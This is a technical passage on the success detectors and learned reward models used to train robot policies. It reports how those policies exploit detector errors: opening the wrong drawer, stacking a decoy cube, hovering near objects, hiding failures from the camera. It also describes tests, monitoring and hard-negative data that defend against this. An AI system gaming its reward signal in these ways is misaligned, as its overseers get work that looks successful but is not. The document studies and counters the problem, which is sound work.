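The two trained groups' rates of wrong-object failure differed by 14.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25. The researchers had chosen this comparison before the first trial, and they ran the three kinds of policy in random order within each round. The groups' success rates differed by 2.5 points, which could easily have arisen by chance. Policies trained on a corrected reward, which ignored movement of the other drawers, had a wrong-object rate of 10.8% on the real arm.

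These policies learned the behavior in simulation. The trials show that it persists on a real robot, but not that a real robot would have learned it by itself. In an earlier test with the second starting policy, wrong-object failures also rose, from 22.5% to 37.5%, though that test had only 40 trials per policy.

**When success falls.** So far, true success had risen along with the failures. Luo and colleagues also found runs in which it fell. They kept the robot's controller fixed and trained only a small selector, which picked one of 24 noise sequences to feed into it. With so few options, training could concentrate on whichever ones scored highest. Two of these runs had 64 test attempts each:

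| | Successes, run 1 | Successes, run 2 | Wrong-object failures, run 1 | Wrong-object failures, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| Trained on ROBOMETER | 4 | 4 | 54 | 53 |
| Trained on true completion | 54 | 58 | 1 | 0 |

ROBOMETER's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 in the first run and from 0.36 to 0.78 in the second. The control shows that the 24 options were good enough for the robot to succeed in most attempts, so the selector did not limit performance. The controller was the starting policy from the second drawer experiment. ROBOMETER scored that policy's wrong-object failures higher on average than its successes, 0.70 against 0.63, and strong optimization favors the behavior that scores highest.

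Such a collapse can occur with only a small change in the score. Luo and colleagues trained selectors for a cube-stacking task on LIV, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text. In four runs, successes fell from 15–24 of 64 attempts to 2–6, and the robot stacked the wrong cube in more than half of the attempts. LIV's average similarity score rose by less than 0.01. When they trained on true completion instead, the robot learned the task even though its LIV score went down.

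### Near-successes scored as successes

Some false positive states are close to the goal. Liang and colleagues' second task for their real arm was to put corn into a pot in the dish rack and then put the lid on.

 The arm had to finish the first step before attempting the second, and the detector decided when to move on.

π0 tended to drop the corn near the pot instead of in it. RoboReward often graded these attempts 5 out of 5, so the robot went on to the lid with the corn still outside the pot. After training, it completed the whole task in 20% of trials, no better than π0 alone, and often dropped the corn in other parts of the rack. With ROBOMETER as the detector, the success rate reached 70%.

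The reward again favoured the error. The robot lost two points per step during the first stage but only one during the second, before the detector's score was added. A false success therefore halved this penalty for every later step. It also led the robot to spend the rest of the attempt on the lid instead of practising with the corn. RoboReward clearly failed to correct π0's habit of missing the pot, but it may not have strengthened it. The policy already did this before training, and Liang and colleagues don't report whether it missed more often afterwards.

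*SOLE-R1* reports a much broader comparison. It introduces a reward model of the same name, which writes out its reasoning about a video before estimating progress. The researchers used this model and several others to train robots on 40 tasks, such as opening drawers, pressing buttons and picking up cans. Every robot started with random movements and no demonstrations, so it could learn only from the model's score. The researchers ran each simulated task three times and each real one once.

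Robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks with SOLE-R1 as the reward, seven with GPT-5, and five with Gemini. Most of the specialized reward models, including ROBOMETER and RoboReward, produced almost no success outside one group of simulated tasks.

To find out why training failed, the researchers compared perceived success with true success. Perceived success was the highest progress score the model gave during each attempt, averaged over attempts, and true success was the same measure computed from the true reward. When GPT-5 or a Gemini model supplied the reward, failures typically combined high perceived success with true success near zero. Because the measure uses the highest score in each attempt, one brief overestimate can make a whole attempt look successful. This combination therefore shows that the model was wrong at some point, but not that training had steered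 the robot toward the error.

The researchers also reviewed 100 attempts by hand, from both simulated and real robots, and assigned each failure to one main type of error:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact or a latch opening | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not settle an object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
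| Gave credit for appearances, such as closeness or alignment | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported success despite visible evidence against it | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The paper describes the first three as recurring across all the models. Only the third, credit for appearances, gives the robot unearned reward. For example, a gripper next to a handle may score as progress although the handle has not moved. SOLE-R1 usually gave such cases moderate scores. A cut-off near 1 would turn these scores into zero reward, but a robot rewarded for progress can still gain reward by hovering beside the handle.

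GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro most often erred by reporting a success that had not happened, such as by treating a gripper close to an object as a completed grasp. This error and credit for appearances together accounted for about 60% of their failures, compared with 24% for SOLE-R1. These figures depend on the judgement of the researchers who built SOLE-R1, and the paper does not give how many attempts were reviewed for each model or separate real robots from simulated ones.

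A further experiment suggests that missing failure examples were part of the cause. When the researchers retrained SOLE-R1 without the genuine failed attempts in its training data, robots exploited it more often, by hovering near objects or lining up with them.

### Failures without exploitation

A robot can also fail because its detector gives it too little reward. This was the more common problem on the tasks that robots did not learn with *SOLE-R1*, where both perceived and true success were low. The model usually identified the task as unfinished, but its scores were too flat or too noisy to guide the robot towards the goal.

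On video, a robot that has found no behavior that earns much reward can look just like one exploiting its detector. The robots hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly, or kept regrasping without moving anything. The detector's score distinguishes the two cases. If the score is high, the robot is being rewarded for a failure, and the detector needs to be stricter. If it is low, the robot hasn't found a rewarding behavior to learn from, and a stricter detector would make the problem worse.

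There is also evidence of training that went well. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, used CLIP, a model that measures how well images match text, to reward agents in two simulated settings. In one, the agent had to find, lift or move objects around a virtual home, and in the other, it had to open apps on an emulated Android phone. CLIP's weights stayed fixed, and the researchers logged the true reward without showing it to the agent.

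True reward and CLIP's reward rose together. CLIP's mistakes left a consistent gap between them, but within the training budget the researchers never saw true reward fall while CLIP's reward kept rising. Larger versions of CLIP were more accurate on recorded attempts, and agents trained with them performed better.

The way they calculated the reward may have helped. They compared the image o with the requested goal l and with a set of other goals l′:

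p = exp( sim(o, l)/τ ) / Σ exp( sim(o, l′)/τ )

Here sim measures how well an image and a text match, τ controls how sharply the formula separates the goals, and the sum runs over all the goals in the set, including the requested one. The agent received a reward of 1 when p passed a cut-off. If the agent lifted the wrong object and the set included a goal naming that object, that goal could match the image better than the requested one and lower p. This would discourage wrong-object failures, but Baumli and colleagues did not test this.

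Their result also depends on defining exploitation as a fall in true reward. By that definition, the main drawer runs of Luo and colleagues would also show no exploitation, since success rose even as the robot increasingly opened the wrong drawer. Detecting this kind of change requires sorting the failures by type as well as measuring total reward. A rise in true reward within one training budget also doesn't guarantee that further training will be safe. ROBOMETER raised true success on the drawer task when training adjusted the whole policy, but lowered it when a selector could concentrate on the highest-scoring options.

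## Testing a detector before training and monitoring it during training

One way to test whether a detector can serve as a reward is to sort the starting policy's failures by type and score each type separately. This is more reliable than the two signs engineers commonly rely on, which are that the detector separates successes from failures on recorded attempts and that the robot's success rate rises once training starts. In the drawer experiments, both signs were good while the robot learned to open the wrong drawer.

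### AUROC and the failures it averages over

The standard measure of how well a detector separates successes from failures is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half, and can be calculated by comparing every recorded success with every recorded failure. Random scoring gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC requires no cut-off and does not depend on the ratio of successes to failures.

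Published scores for success detectors are high. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors on 150 successful and 129 failed attempts by real robot arms. ROBOMETER's success output scored 0.930. The paper's training-free method, also called TOPReward, scored 0.939 or 0.965, depending on the size of the underlying vision-language model.

AUROC does depend on the mix of failures, however. Luo and colleagues make this explicit by dividing the failures into wrong-object failures, W, and all others, N. With S for the successes and A for the AUROC between two groups,

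A(S, all failures) = λ · A(S, W) + (1 − λ) · A(S, N)

where λ is the share of failures that are wrong-object failures. The formula is exact, because every success–failure pair contains a failure of one kind or the other.

In the drawer task, the starting policy's 512 attempts comprised 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures, so λ = 72/424 = 0.17. ROBOMETER separated successes from the other failures with an AUROC of 0.914, but from wrong-object failures with only 0.539, barely better than chance. Together these give

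0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

A high overall AUROC can hide a detector's failure to rank successes above wrong-drawer attempts. ROBOMETER's overall AUROC was 0.85, but it would still have been 0.76 if ROBOMETER had scored every wrong-drawer attempt above every success. Something close to that happened with the second drawer layout. Over 20,992 attempts by policies at different stages of training, the overall AUROC was 0.81, although successes outscored wrong-drawer attempts in only 37% of pairs.

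Other summary scores, such as F1, also don't show whether a detector's remaining errors are scattered or all of one kind. F1 combines *precision*, the share of accepted attempts that are real successes, with *recall*, the share of real successes that the detector accepts. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains policies inside a learned video simulator, with a success classifier as the reward. It reports an F1 score above 0.95 on every task and concludes that the classifier effectively mitigates reward hacking. True success rose in its tests from 34% to 58% on average with the larger of two data budgets, so exploitation did not ruin the policies.

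A detector can be tested without failed attempts by scoring each video under the instructions for other tasks. Chen and colleagues did this for 20 tasks and measured how much of the normalized score fell on the correct pairings of video and instruction. Chance would give 0.05. TOPReward reached 0.42 and ROBOMETER 0.149, although ROBOMETER had detected success almost as well as TOPReward in a separate test. The two tests used different ROBOMETER outputs, so they are not strictly comparable, but a low score on the pairing test is a reason to look for wrong-object failures.

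### Four steps before training

Separating the AUROC by failure type is still not enough to predict what training will do. Under the exponential tilt, a failure becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace, even when success scores higher. Luo and colleagues turn this condition into a test:

1. Run the starting policy on a fixed set of starting conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, using simulator state or a person's judgement.
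3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The same steps work for any other type of failure that someone can define. Step 4 uses all attempts for comparison in the drawer task, but only correct stacks in the stacking task.

Luo and colleagues applied the test to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward:

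| Task and reward | Mean score of wrong-object failures | Mean score of competing attempts | Predicted change | Wrong-object rate before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, ROBOMETER | 0.61 | 0.32 | Rise* | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward | 0.95 | 0.79 | Rise | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, ROBOMETER's published training recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Rise | 14% → 25% |
| Second drawer layout, ROBOMETER | 0.70 | 0.34 | Rise* | 17% → 20% |
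| Drawer, corrected ROBOMETER | 0.19 | 0.27 | No rise | 14% → 16% |
| Stacking, decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | 0.45 | 0.67 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, corrected ROBOMETER | 0.01 | 0.55 | No rise | 20% → 0% |

*\*Prediction made after training.*

The corrected versions of ROBOMETER ignore movement of objects that the instruction doesn't name. Their rise from 14% to 16% on the drawer task matches what happened when the researchers rewarded true completion.

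All nine predictions were correct, and seven of them were made before training, but they all came from one research group and covered only two simulated tasks and two reward models. The test predicts only the direction of the change. The gap between the two means was 0.29 for ROBOMETER on the first drawer layout and 0.07 for its published recipe, which uses a different reward scale, but the wrong-object rate rose by 11 points in both cases.

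### The stacking predictions

The stacking experiments are the hardest test of the method because small changes to the scene reversed the prediction. The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube lay nearby. The starting policy chose between the cubes mainly by position. In one scene with a near-red decoy, 74% of its stacks used the cube in the first position before the researchers swapped the cubes, and 78% did afterward.

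With the near-red decoy, ROBOMETER also scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second position, whichever cube the robot had used. When the decoy was in that position, wrong stacks scored 0.67 on average and correct ones 0.55, so Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase the wrong stacks. Over three training runs, wrong stacks rose from 20% of attempts to 69%. Training on true success instead of ROBOMETER's scores eliminated them.

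When the researchers swapped the cubes, the correct one was in the position that ROBOMETER favoured. They predicted that wrong stacks would not increase, and wrong stacks disappeared. Comparing wrong stacks with all attempts would have raised a false alarm, because wrong stacks had a mean score of 0.52 and the average for all attempts was 0.34.

For the third prediction, the decoy was back in the second position, but its colour varied between near-red and blue during training. ROBOMETER gave stacks of the blue decoy only 0.17. The policy chooses the same position for both colours, so the relevant score is their average, about 0.45, which was below the 0.67 for correct stacks. Wrong stacks disappeared again, even with the near-red decoy. The robot learned to stack the correct cube, with success rates of 84% in this arrangement and 88% in the swapped one, using the same reward that had previously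 led it to stack the wrong cube.

Someone applying the test therefore has to know how the policy chooses between objects. They can find out directly by swapping the objects and running the policy again.

### Cost and blind spots

The test took 120 to 512 attempts in these studies, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. Without a simulator, a person can label that many test videos by hand. Luo and colleagues also scored their 120 real-arm trials of the starting policy. ROBOMETER's scores averaged 0.59 on the ten wrong-drawer failures and 0.10 overall, so these failures would be expected to increase during training. Nobody has tested this prediction by training a policy on the real cabinet.

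The test covers only failures that the starting policy already produces and that someone has defined. If the policy reaches a false positive state in one attempt in a thousand, there is a 60% chance that 512 attempts will not include it, and an 89% chance that 120 attempts won't. Behaviour that appears only during training, such as hiding an object from the camera, may be missing from the test. A failure without its own category will count among the other failures, whose low average score can hide a few very high ones.

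Strong optimization favours the highest-scoring attempts, so watching those is useful as well as comparing mean scores. Among the 20,992 attempts on the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 that ROBOMETER scored highest were wrong-drawer failures.

### Choosing a cut-off

With a thresholded reward, the mean reward for each outcome is the share of attempts with that outcome that the detector accepts, so the four-step test compares acceptance rates.

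A stricter cut-off usually exchanges false positives for false negatives. *VLAW* gives a small example, in which the researchers labelled 40 robot videos by hand and compared two ways of using the same vision-language model:

| Rule for accepting a video | Successes accepted (of 22) | Failures accepted (of 18) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers "yes" | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| Probability of "yes" exceeds 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 83% |

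The stricter rule removed six of the eight false positives but also lost a third of the successes that the model had accepted. This loss was acceptable in *VLAW* because it used the accepted videos as training examples for the policy and could generate hundreds more in a learned simulator. A robot that learns directly from the reward would receive no reward for more than half of its successes. The stricter rule accepted two of the 18 failures, but with so few failures tested, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 35%.

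Precision also depends on how often the policy succeeds. In the hand-labelled set, 55% of the videos showed successes. If the acceptance rates stayed the same but the robot succeeded in only 5% of attempts, precision under the stricter rule would fall from 83% to about 18%. An engineer should therefore measure precision on attempts by the policy in training, and again as that policy changes.

In *Recovery Chaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) monitor their success classifiers during training. Their simulated arm learns to recover from mistakes, such as hitting a shelf, until it can hand control back to a set of hand-written routines. They can check whether a handover would work by simulating the rest of the task, but this is slow. They therefore train classifiers to predict the result and use a confident prediction to set the reward without a simulation. They set the confidence cut-offs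 for high precision, keep retraining the classifiers on the current policy's attempts, and use a classifier only while its precision is at least 0.95. Otherwise, the simulation determines the reward. On the shelf task, the robot learned from fewer simulated steps than when every handover was checked by simulation, and it recovered about as often. On a real robot, a person would usually have to do the slow check.

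A detector's cut-off has to be chosen using labelled attempts, because its output may not match the probability of success. Liang and colleagues trained ROBOMETER's success output on videos in which only the last frame counted as a success, and they gave the rarer label extra weight to balance the two. This weighting raises the output. If one training frame in eight were a success, for example, an output of 0.6 would correspond to a probability of about 18% on the training data.

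How often the system applies the cut-off also affects how many failed attempts it accepts, so the error rate that matters is the one for whole attempts. Zhu and colleagues choose their cut-off on validation data, then slide a short window along each video and accept the attempt if any clip scores above it. A classifier that wrongly accepts one clip in a thousand would accept about 18% of failed attempts containing 200 clips if its errors were independent. The real figure would probably be lower because neighbouring clips look alike.

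Changing the cut-off cannot correct a detector that scores a failure above a success. When Luo and colleagues applied ROBOMETER's cut-off of 0.6 to recorded drawer attempts, the detector accepted 89% of wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of successes, and about 41% of the attempts it accepted were failures. It also signalled success earlier for the wrong drawer, at step 236 on average compared with step 295 for a real success, so under the published recipe the robot would receive fewer penalties for opening the wrong drawer. With cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7, successes still earned more total reward than wrong-drawer failures in only 15% and 12% of pairs.

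### Tracking score and true success

During training, the policy can find detector errors that did not appear in the test. The basic safeguard is to pause learning at regular intervals, run the current policy from the same set of starting conditions, and plot the detector's mean score alongside the true success rate. Luo and colleagues did this after every ten of their 40 training rounds. If the score rises while true success stays flat or falls, the policy has probably started to exploit the detector. This pattern appears in Luo and colleagues' selector runs and in many of the failures that *SOLE-R1* reports.

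The plot can look healthy when the policy is getting worse in one particular way. These are the changes during training on the second drawer layout:

| Reward used in training | ROBOMETER's mean score | Success (percentage points) | Wrong-object failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOMETER | +0.061 | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| True completion | +0.056 | +13.3 | −1.6 |

The score rose by almost the same amount in both cases. The success rate also rose in both, though less with ROBOMETER. Only the number of wrong-object failures rose in one case and fell in the other. The plot therefore needs a separate line for each known type of failure.

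To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 25%, as in the first drawer task, an engineer would need to label about 200 attempts before training and another 200 afterwards. On a real robot, this may be practical only a few times per run.

### Checking a sample of detected successes

Between these evaluations, a person can check a random sample of the attempts the detector has just accepted. This takes less work than labelling every attempt and focuses on the errors that training reinforces. The sample must be random, because someone who picks the clearest videos will miss the doubtful ones. The person should also see the scene itself or a second camera view, since a robot that hides an object from the detector's camera can also mislead a person watching the same video.

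A clean sample limits the error rate but does not show that it is zero. If a fraction f of detected successes are false, the chance that n random checks find none is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 50 clean checks, the upper limit f is 5.8%, so about one detected success in 17 could still be false. The limit falls to 3% with 100 clean checks and 1% with 300, or roughly 3/n for n clean checks. If one of the 50 detected successes turns out to be false, the limit rises to about 9%.

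Checking a small sample of detected successes is enough to expose a badly flawed detector. In the bowl task of Liang and colleagues, 45 of RoboReward's 51 detected successes were false, so checking even five at random would almost certainly have revealed the problem. Showing that a detector is good takes many more checks. ROBOMETER's 18 detections in the same task were all correct, but if they are treated as a random sample, up to 15% of its detections could still be false.

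These limits apply only to the policy that produced the sample. If the robot discovers a new false positive state tomorrow, today's 50 clean checks won't reveal it, and averaging them with later checks will hide the change. It is better to draw each sample from recent attempts and report its results separately.

Checking can also run continuously. Vats and colleagues run the full simulation in a random 20% of the cases where a classifier predicts success with high confidence, partly to keep its training data balanced. At that rate, an exploit repeated ten times has about an 11% chance of never being checked. On a real robot, a person could inspect a random 20% of detected successes.

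When the checks reveal a false success that fits no existing category, the engineer can add a category and repeat the four-step test, starting from the current policy. That policy's attempts now include the new failure, so the engineer can use the test to predict whether further training will make it more common.

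## Collecting negative examples before training starts

An engineer can remove some false positives before the robot makes its first attempt. If the mug detector accepts an empty coaster, adding images of empty coasters labelled as failures to its training data should correct the error before the policy can earn reward from it. The most useful additions are *hard negatives*, failures that resemble success. A person can stage them for a single task, and developers of general reward models produce them in bulk, mostly from existing demonstrations.

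### The HIL-SERL recipe

The HIL-SERL system of Luo and colleagues uses a separate classifier for nearly every task. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose the cameras. A wrist camera gives a close view, and side cameras cover what it misses. The software crops each image to the relevant area and shrinks it to 128×128 pixels.
2. Steer the arm through the task with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves in three dimensions, and click its button when the task is complete. Images marked by a click count as successes and all others as failures.
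3. Train the classifier. ResNet-10, an image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, converts each image into a list of features, and a small two-layer network converts those into a probability of success, p.
4. Look for images that the classifier gets wrong, record more like them and train it again. The researchers did this only for some tasks.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is

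−y · log p − (1 − y) · log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure image scored at 0.95 adds 3.0 to the loss, while one scored at 0.05 adds only 0.05. Training therefore corrects a confidently accepted failure strongly, but only if someone has put it in the training set.

The usual 200 success images and 1,000 failure images come from about ten attempts of ten seconds each, or about 12 images per second, so many are nearly identical. Most of the failure images also show stages on the way to success, because the operator is doing the task properly. Other kinds of failure have to come from step 4. One way to find them is to display the classifier's output while steering the arm into situations that might fool it. The images used to measure accuracy should come from separate attempts, since otherwise most of them will nearly duplicate training images.

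The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 95%, for installing a solid-state drive and for mounting the top of a shelf, to 99%, for passing an object between two arms. Even a 99% accurate classifier has many chances to mistake a failure for a success in a 100-step attempt. Yet the trained policies succeeded in 100% of evaluation trials on every task, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. Only one task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, had no classifier, and a person labelled each attempt instead.

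SERL, the earlier software package by Luo and colleagues, used classifiers in two tasks, routing a cable into a clip and moving an object between two bins. The policies succeeded in all 100 test trials of each task.

Small classifiers can clearly be good enough, but these robots had help avoiding the classifiers' errors. Both systems started from about 20 human demonstrations per task and drew half of each training batch from stored demonstration data. In HIL-SERL, a person also took over the arm when it got stuck or ran into trouble. A policy with this much guidance is less likely to find an unusual state that triggers a false positive than one that starts with random movements. Neither paper tests how much the extra examples from step 4 contributed.

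### Changing the instruction or the video

General reward models need examples of failure from many robots and scenes, but public robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. RoboReward and ROBOMETER turned those demonstrations into negative examples.

*RoboReward* describes two methods of making negative examples. The first keeps the video and replaces the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove is a success for its original instruction, a partial success for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". One language model describes the video and plans four new instructions that the robot fulfilled to different degrees, one for each grade from 1 to 4. A second model writes the instructions, and the first checks them and rejects inconsistent sets. The second method keeps the instruction but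 cuts the video off early, so that the robot appears to stop before finishing.

The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model with and without these negatives. They measured the average distance between its grades and the correct ones on the five-point scale:

| Training data | Error on the full benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
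| Without any synthetic negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |

RoboArena is a collection of human-graded real successes and failures on one type of robot. Every row's training data included it. Without synthetic negatives, every training video from outside RoboArena was a success, so the model probably learned to give high grades to anything that looked like those videos.

The large improvement on the full benchmark partly reflects how the researchers built the test. Outside RoboArena, the test failures are also synthetic, made from videos of successful demonstrations. On RoboArena's real failures, the synthetic negatives made almost no difference. They may help more with real failures on other robots, but the benchmark doesn't include any.

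Liang and colleagues used two similar methods for ROBOMETER. They paired a video with the instruction from a different video and set its progress target to zero throughout. They also played part of a successful video forwards and then backwards. For example, a mug moves onto a coaster and then slides off again, and the progress targets rise and then fall.

The researchers also added videos of real failed attempts. These videos had no progress labels, so the researchers paired each one with a better attempt at the same task and trained the model to predict which was better. This avoids having to decide, for instance, whether a robot that lifted an object and then dropped it was 40% or 60% finished.

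Adding real failures to the successful and altered training videos improved ROBOMETER. On robots and scenes outside the training data, its agreement with the correct ranking of attempts rose from 0.54 to 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no agreement. The average gap between its final rewards for successes and failures widened from 0.24 to 0.32. In a smaller experiment in simulation, adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes raised the ranking score from 0.74 to 0.92. Policies that used this version for training also learned two new tasks faster than policies that used the versions trained without real failures.

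### Disturbing a successful demonstration

Every frame of a rewound video comes from a successful attempt, so the video cannot show a gripper closing beside a can or a robot dropping an object halfway to its destination. *SOLE-R1* produces such failures by changing the robot's actions in a simulator.

Each attempt began by following an expert demonstration. At a chosen moment, the robot stopped following it and took several random actions. The attempt then either ended or returned to a later point in the demonstration. Progress was calculated from the simulator's measurements of the distances between the gripper, the object and the goal, so a robot that moved closer to an object without moving it received only partial credit.

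They also spread the failures evenly across the stages of each task. For picking up and placing an object, they used seven levels, from never approaching the object to placing it at the target. Without this balance, early mistakes could outnumber failures near the end, which a detector is most likely to confuse with success. The researchers found that balanced data led to fewer inflated progress estimates than data dominated by expert behaviour.

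They had no simulator for the real videos, so they reversed sections of the recordings, much as Liang and colleagues did. For comparison, they retrained the model on only expert demonstrations and reversed videos, leaving out the attempts disturbed by random actions, and repeated the reinforcement learning experiments with the same settings.

Exploitation increased substantially, and robots learned both to hover near objects and to hide evidence of failure. Reversed videos evidently could not replace real failures produced by a robot. The results were usually less extreme than when GPT-5 or Gemini was the reward model.

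This is the most direct evidence that collecting negatives in advance reduces exploitation, because the researchers trained policies on both versions instead of only comparing scores on recorded videos. The paper shows the size of the effect only in plots. Removing the model's general training in spatial reasoning also increased exploitation, so a detector needs more than failure examples to resist exploitation.

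### Matching each success with a similar failure

A detector trained on failures as well as successes may still learn the wrong difference between them. If all the successes show a tidy table and all the failures a cluttered one, the detector can separate them by the clutter alone. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by matching each success with a failure that looks almost the same.

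Their system uses a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change if the robot takes a given sequence of actions. The reward is higher when the predicted future is closer to that of a successful demonstration. A world model trained only on successes can make an error much like a false positive. It may predict that an object will rise even after the gripper has closed slightly to one side of it.

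Liu and colleagues collected failures from two sources. They disturbed the robot or moved objects in a simulator, which produced obvious mistakes such as knocking things over. They also ran partly trained policies, which tended to fail at critical moments by narrowly missing a grasp or letting go too early.

For each short section of a successful attempt, they searched failures of the same task near the moment when things went wrong. They chose the section whose image features were closest to those of the success, then trained the world model to separate the two. The loss for one pair is

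max(0, m − d)

where d is the distance between the model's internal representations of the two predicted futures and m is a margin, set to 0.7. Pairs closer than the margin produce a loss that pushes them apart, and pairs beyond it produce none. Training therefore concentrates on successes and failures that the model still confuses.

After this stage, a simple classifier reading the world model's predictions separated successful from failed attempts with an AUROC of 0.87, up from 0.81. Policies trained with the reward also improved. On 12 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, the success rates were:

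| Training of the world model | Standard scenes | Randomized scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No world model | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Successes only | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| Successes and failures | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| Successes and failures, then matched pairs | 85.7% | 86.1% |

Adding failures alone raised success by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points, and the matched pairs added about 2.6 more. It is unclear how much of the second gain came from choosing similar pairs, because the comparison did not include a model trained to separate randomly chosen pairs. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, compared with 7 for each of two policies trained without the method. This difference could easily be due to chance.

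The policies also had little freedom to exploit the reward, because they were learning to imitate expert actions at the same time. The experiments support matching as a way to teach a network to distinguish success from failure, but they are a weaker test of whether it withstands strong optimization.

### A checklist for the mug

The same ideas apply to a classifier that someone trains in an afternoon. For the mug task, an operator can stage five kinds of failure and match each with successes that look similar in every other respect:

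| Failure | What to vary | Matching successes |
|---|---|---|
| Mug beside the coaster | Side and distance, including mugs that touch the coaster | Mug close to each edge but completely within the coaster |
| Mug half on the coaster | Direction and amount of overhang | The same positions, moved just far enough inwards |
| Gripper hiding the mug | Arm position and how much of the mug it covers | Gripper nearby, with the mug in full view on the coaster |
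| Another mug on the coaster | Colour, shape and the position of the correct mug | Correct mug on the coaster, with the other mug beside it |
| Empty scene | Arm pose, with and without the coaster | The same arm poses, with the mug on the coaster |

**Mug beside the coaster.** These images train the classifier not to report success just because both objects are in view. Ordinary demonstrations supply many of them, but usually with the mug on the side from which the robot approaches. The policy may push the mug past the coaster, so the operator should also photograph it on the far side.

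The task requires the whole mug to be on the coaster, so a mug that overhangs by even a few millimetres counts as a failure. The classifier may not be able to detect such a small overhang at 128×128 pixels. If people can't reliably tell successes from failures in the shrunken images, more examples won't help, and the engineer needs a closer view or a looser definition of success.

When the gripper fully hides the mug, a single image cannot show where the mug is. The safest rule is to label all such images as failures, even when the mug is on the coaster, so that the robot has to move its arm away to earn the reward. But without success images that show the gripper near the coaster and the mug visibly on it, the classifier might learn to reject any image with the gripper near the coaster.

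The wrong-object failure, in which another mug is on the coaster, matters only if another mug can appear during training. If one can, the operator should collect these examples with the actual mugs that will be on the table. Placing the correct mug in the background of some failures prevents the classifier from accepting an image just because that mug is visible.

The negative examples should include images with no mug. The robot that Singh described in 2019 earned a perfect score with an odd arm pose, so these images should show the arm in many poses, including hovering over the coaster and positions that no operator would use for the task.

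After training, the operator can stage each failure again in new positions and record the false positive rate for each row.

### Why a fixed set is not enough

The checklist contains only failures that somebody thought of. A classifier can generalize from these to similar states, but the policy may reach states where that generalization fails. Xu and Denil's training data contained many failed attempts, yet their robot learned to drop a banana outside the camera's view.

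A success detector can still accept a kind of failure that its developers anticipated. ROBOMETER was trained on videos paired with the wrong instruction, but policies in experiments by Luo and colleagues still learned to open the wrong drawer. On the second drawer layout, ROBOMETER separated successes from all other kinds of failure with an AUROC of 0.96, so its weakness was specific to the choice of drawer.

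How Liang and colleagues chose mismatched instructions may explain this. They paired videos with instructions from different tasks across a dataset of more than a million attempts. A typical pair might combine a video of a robot folding a towel with an instruction to open a drawer, which the model can reject without telling one drawer from another. Random pairing will rarely produce a much harder example, such as a video of a robot opening one drawer with an instruction to open another in the same cabinet.

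RoboReward's negative examples were closer to wrong-object failures. Its replacement instructions referred to objects visible in the video, and its grading rules gave the lowest score to a robot that handled a completely different object. But when Liang and colleagues used RoboReward to train a real arm, it gave top grades to wrong-object failures. A detector trained on a type of failure in many other scenes may still miss it in a new one.

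If engineers already know about a failure, they can record examples of it in the robot's own workspace, with the same objects and cameras. Unknown failures are harder to collect because some appear only after the policy starts learning, and a detector that was trained beforehand and then frozen cannot learn from them.

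## Retraining the detector on states the policy visits

An engineer can let the robot find failures rather than guess them in advance. After each round of practice, the engineer retrains the detector, adding the states the robot just reached as failure examples. The best-known method of this kind is VICE (variational inverse control with events), which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018. It labels every state the policy visits as a failure without anyone checking, even though some may be real successes.

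### Success as an event with a probability

In VICE, the detector learns the probability of the success event, p(e = 1 | s, a), which can depend on the action as well as the state. Fu and colleagues treat the success examples as a sample of the moments when the event happened, so a good detector is one under which these examples are typical.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Imagine a reference robot that chooses its actions uniformly at random. The states and actions that accompany the event follow the distribution

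p(s, a | e = 1) ∝ p(e = 1 | s, a) · p̄(s, a)

where p̄(s, a) is how often the reference robot would be in state s and take action a. The detector only has to learn the event probability. Training adjusts it to make the success examples as likely as possible, and each adjustment goes in the direction

(average of ∇ log p over the success examples) − (average of ∇ log p over samples from the model)

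Here ∇ log p is the change in the network's weights that most quickly raises the log-probability of a given state and action. The first average raises the probability of the success examples. Probabilities sum to 1 and cannot all rise, so the second average lowers the probability of the states and actions that are currently most likely under the model.

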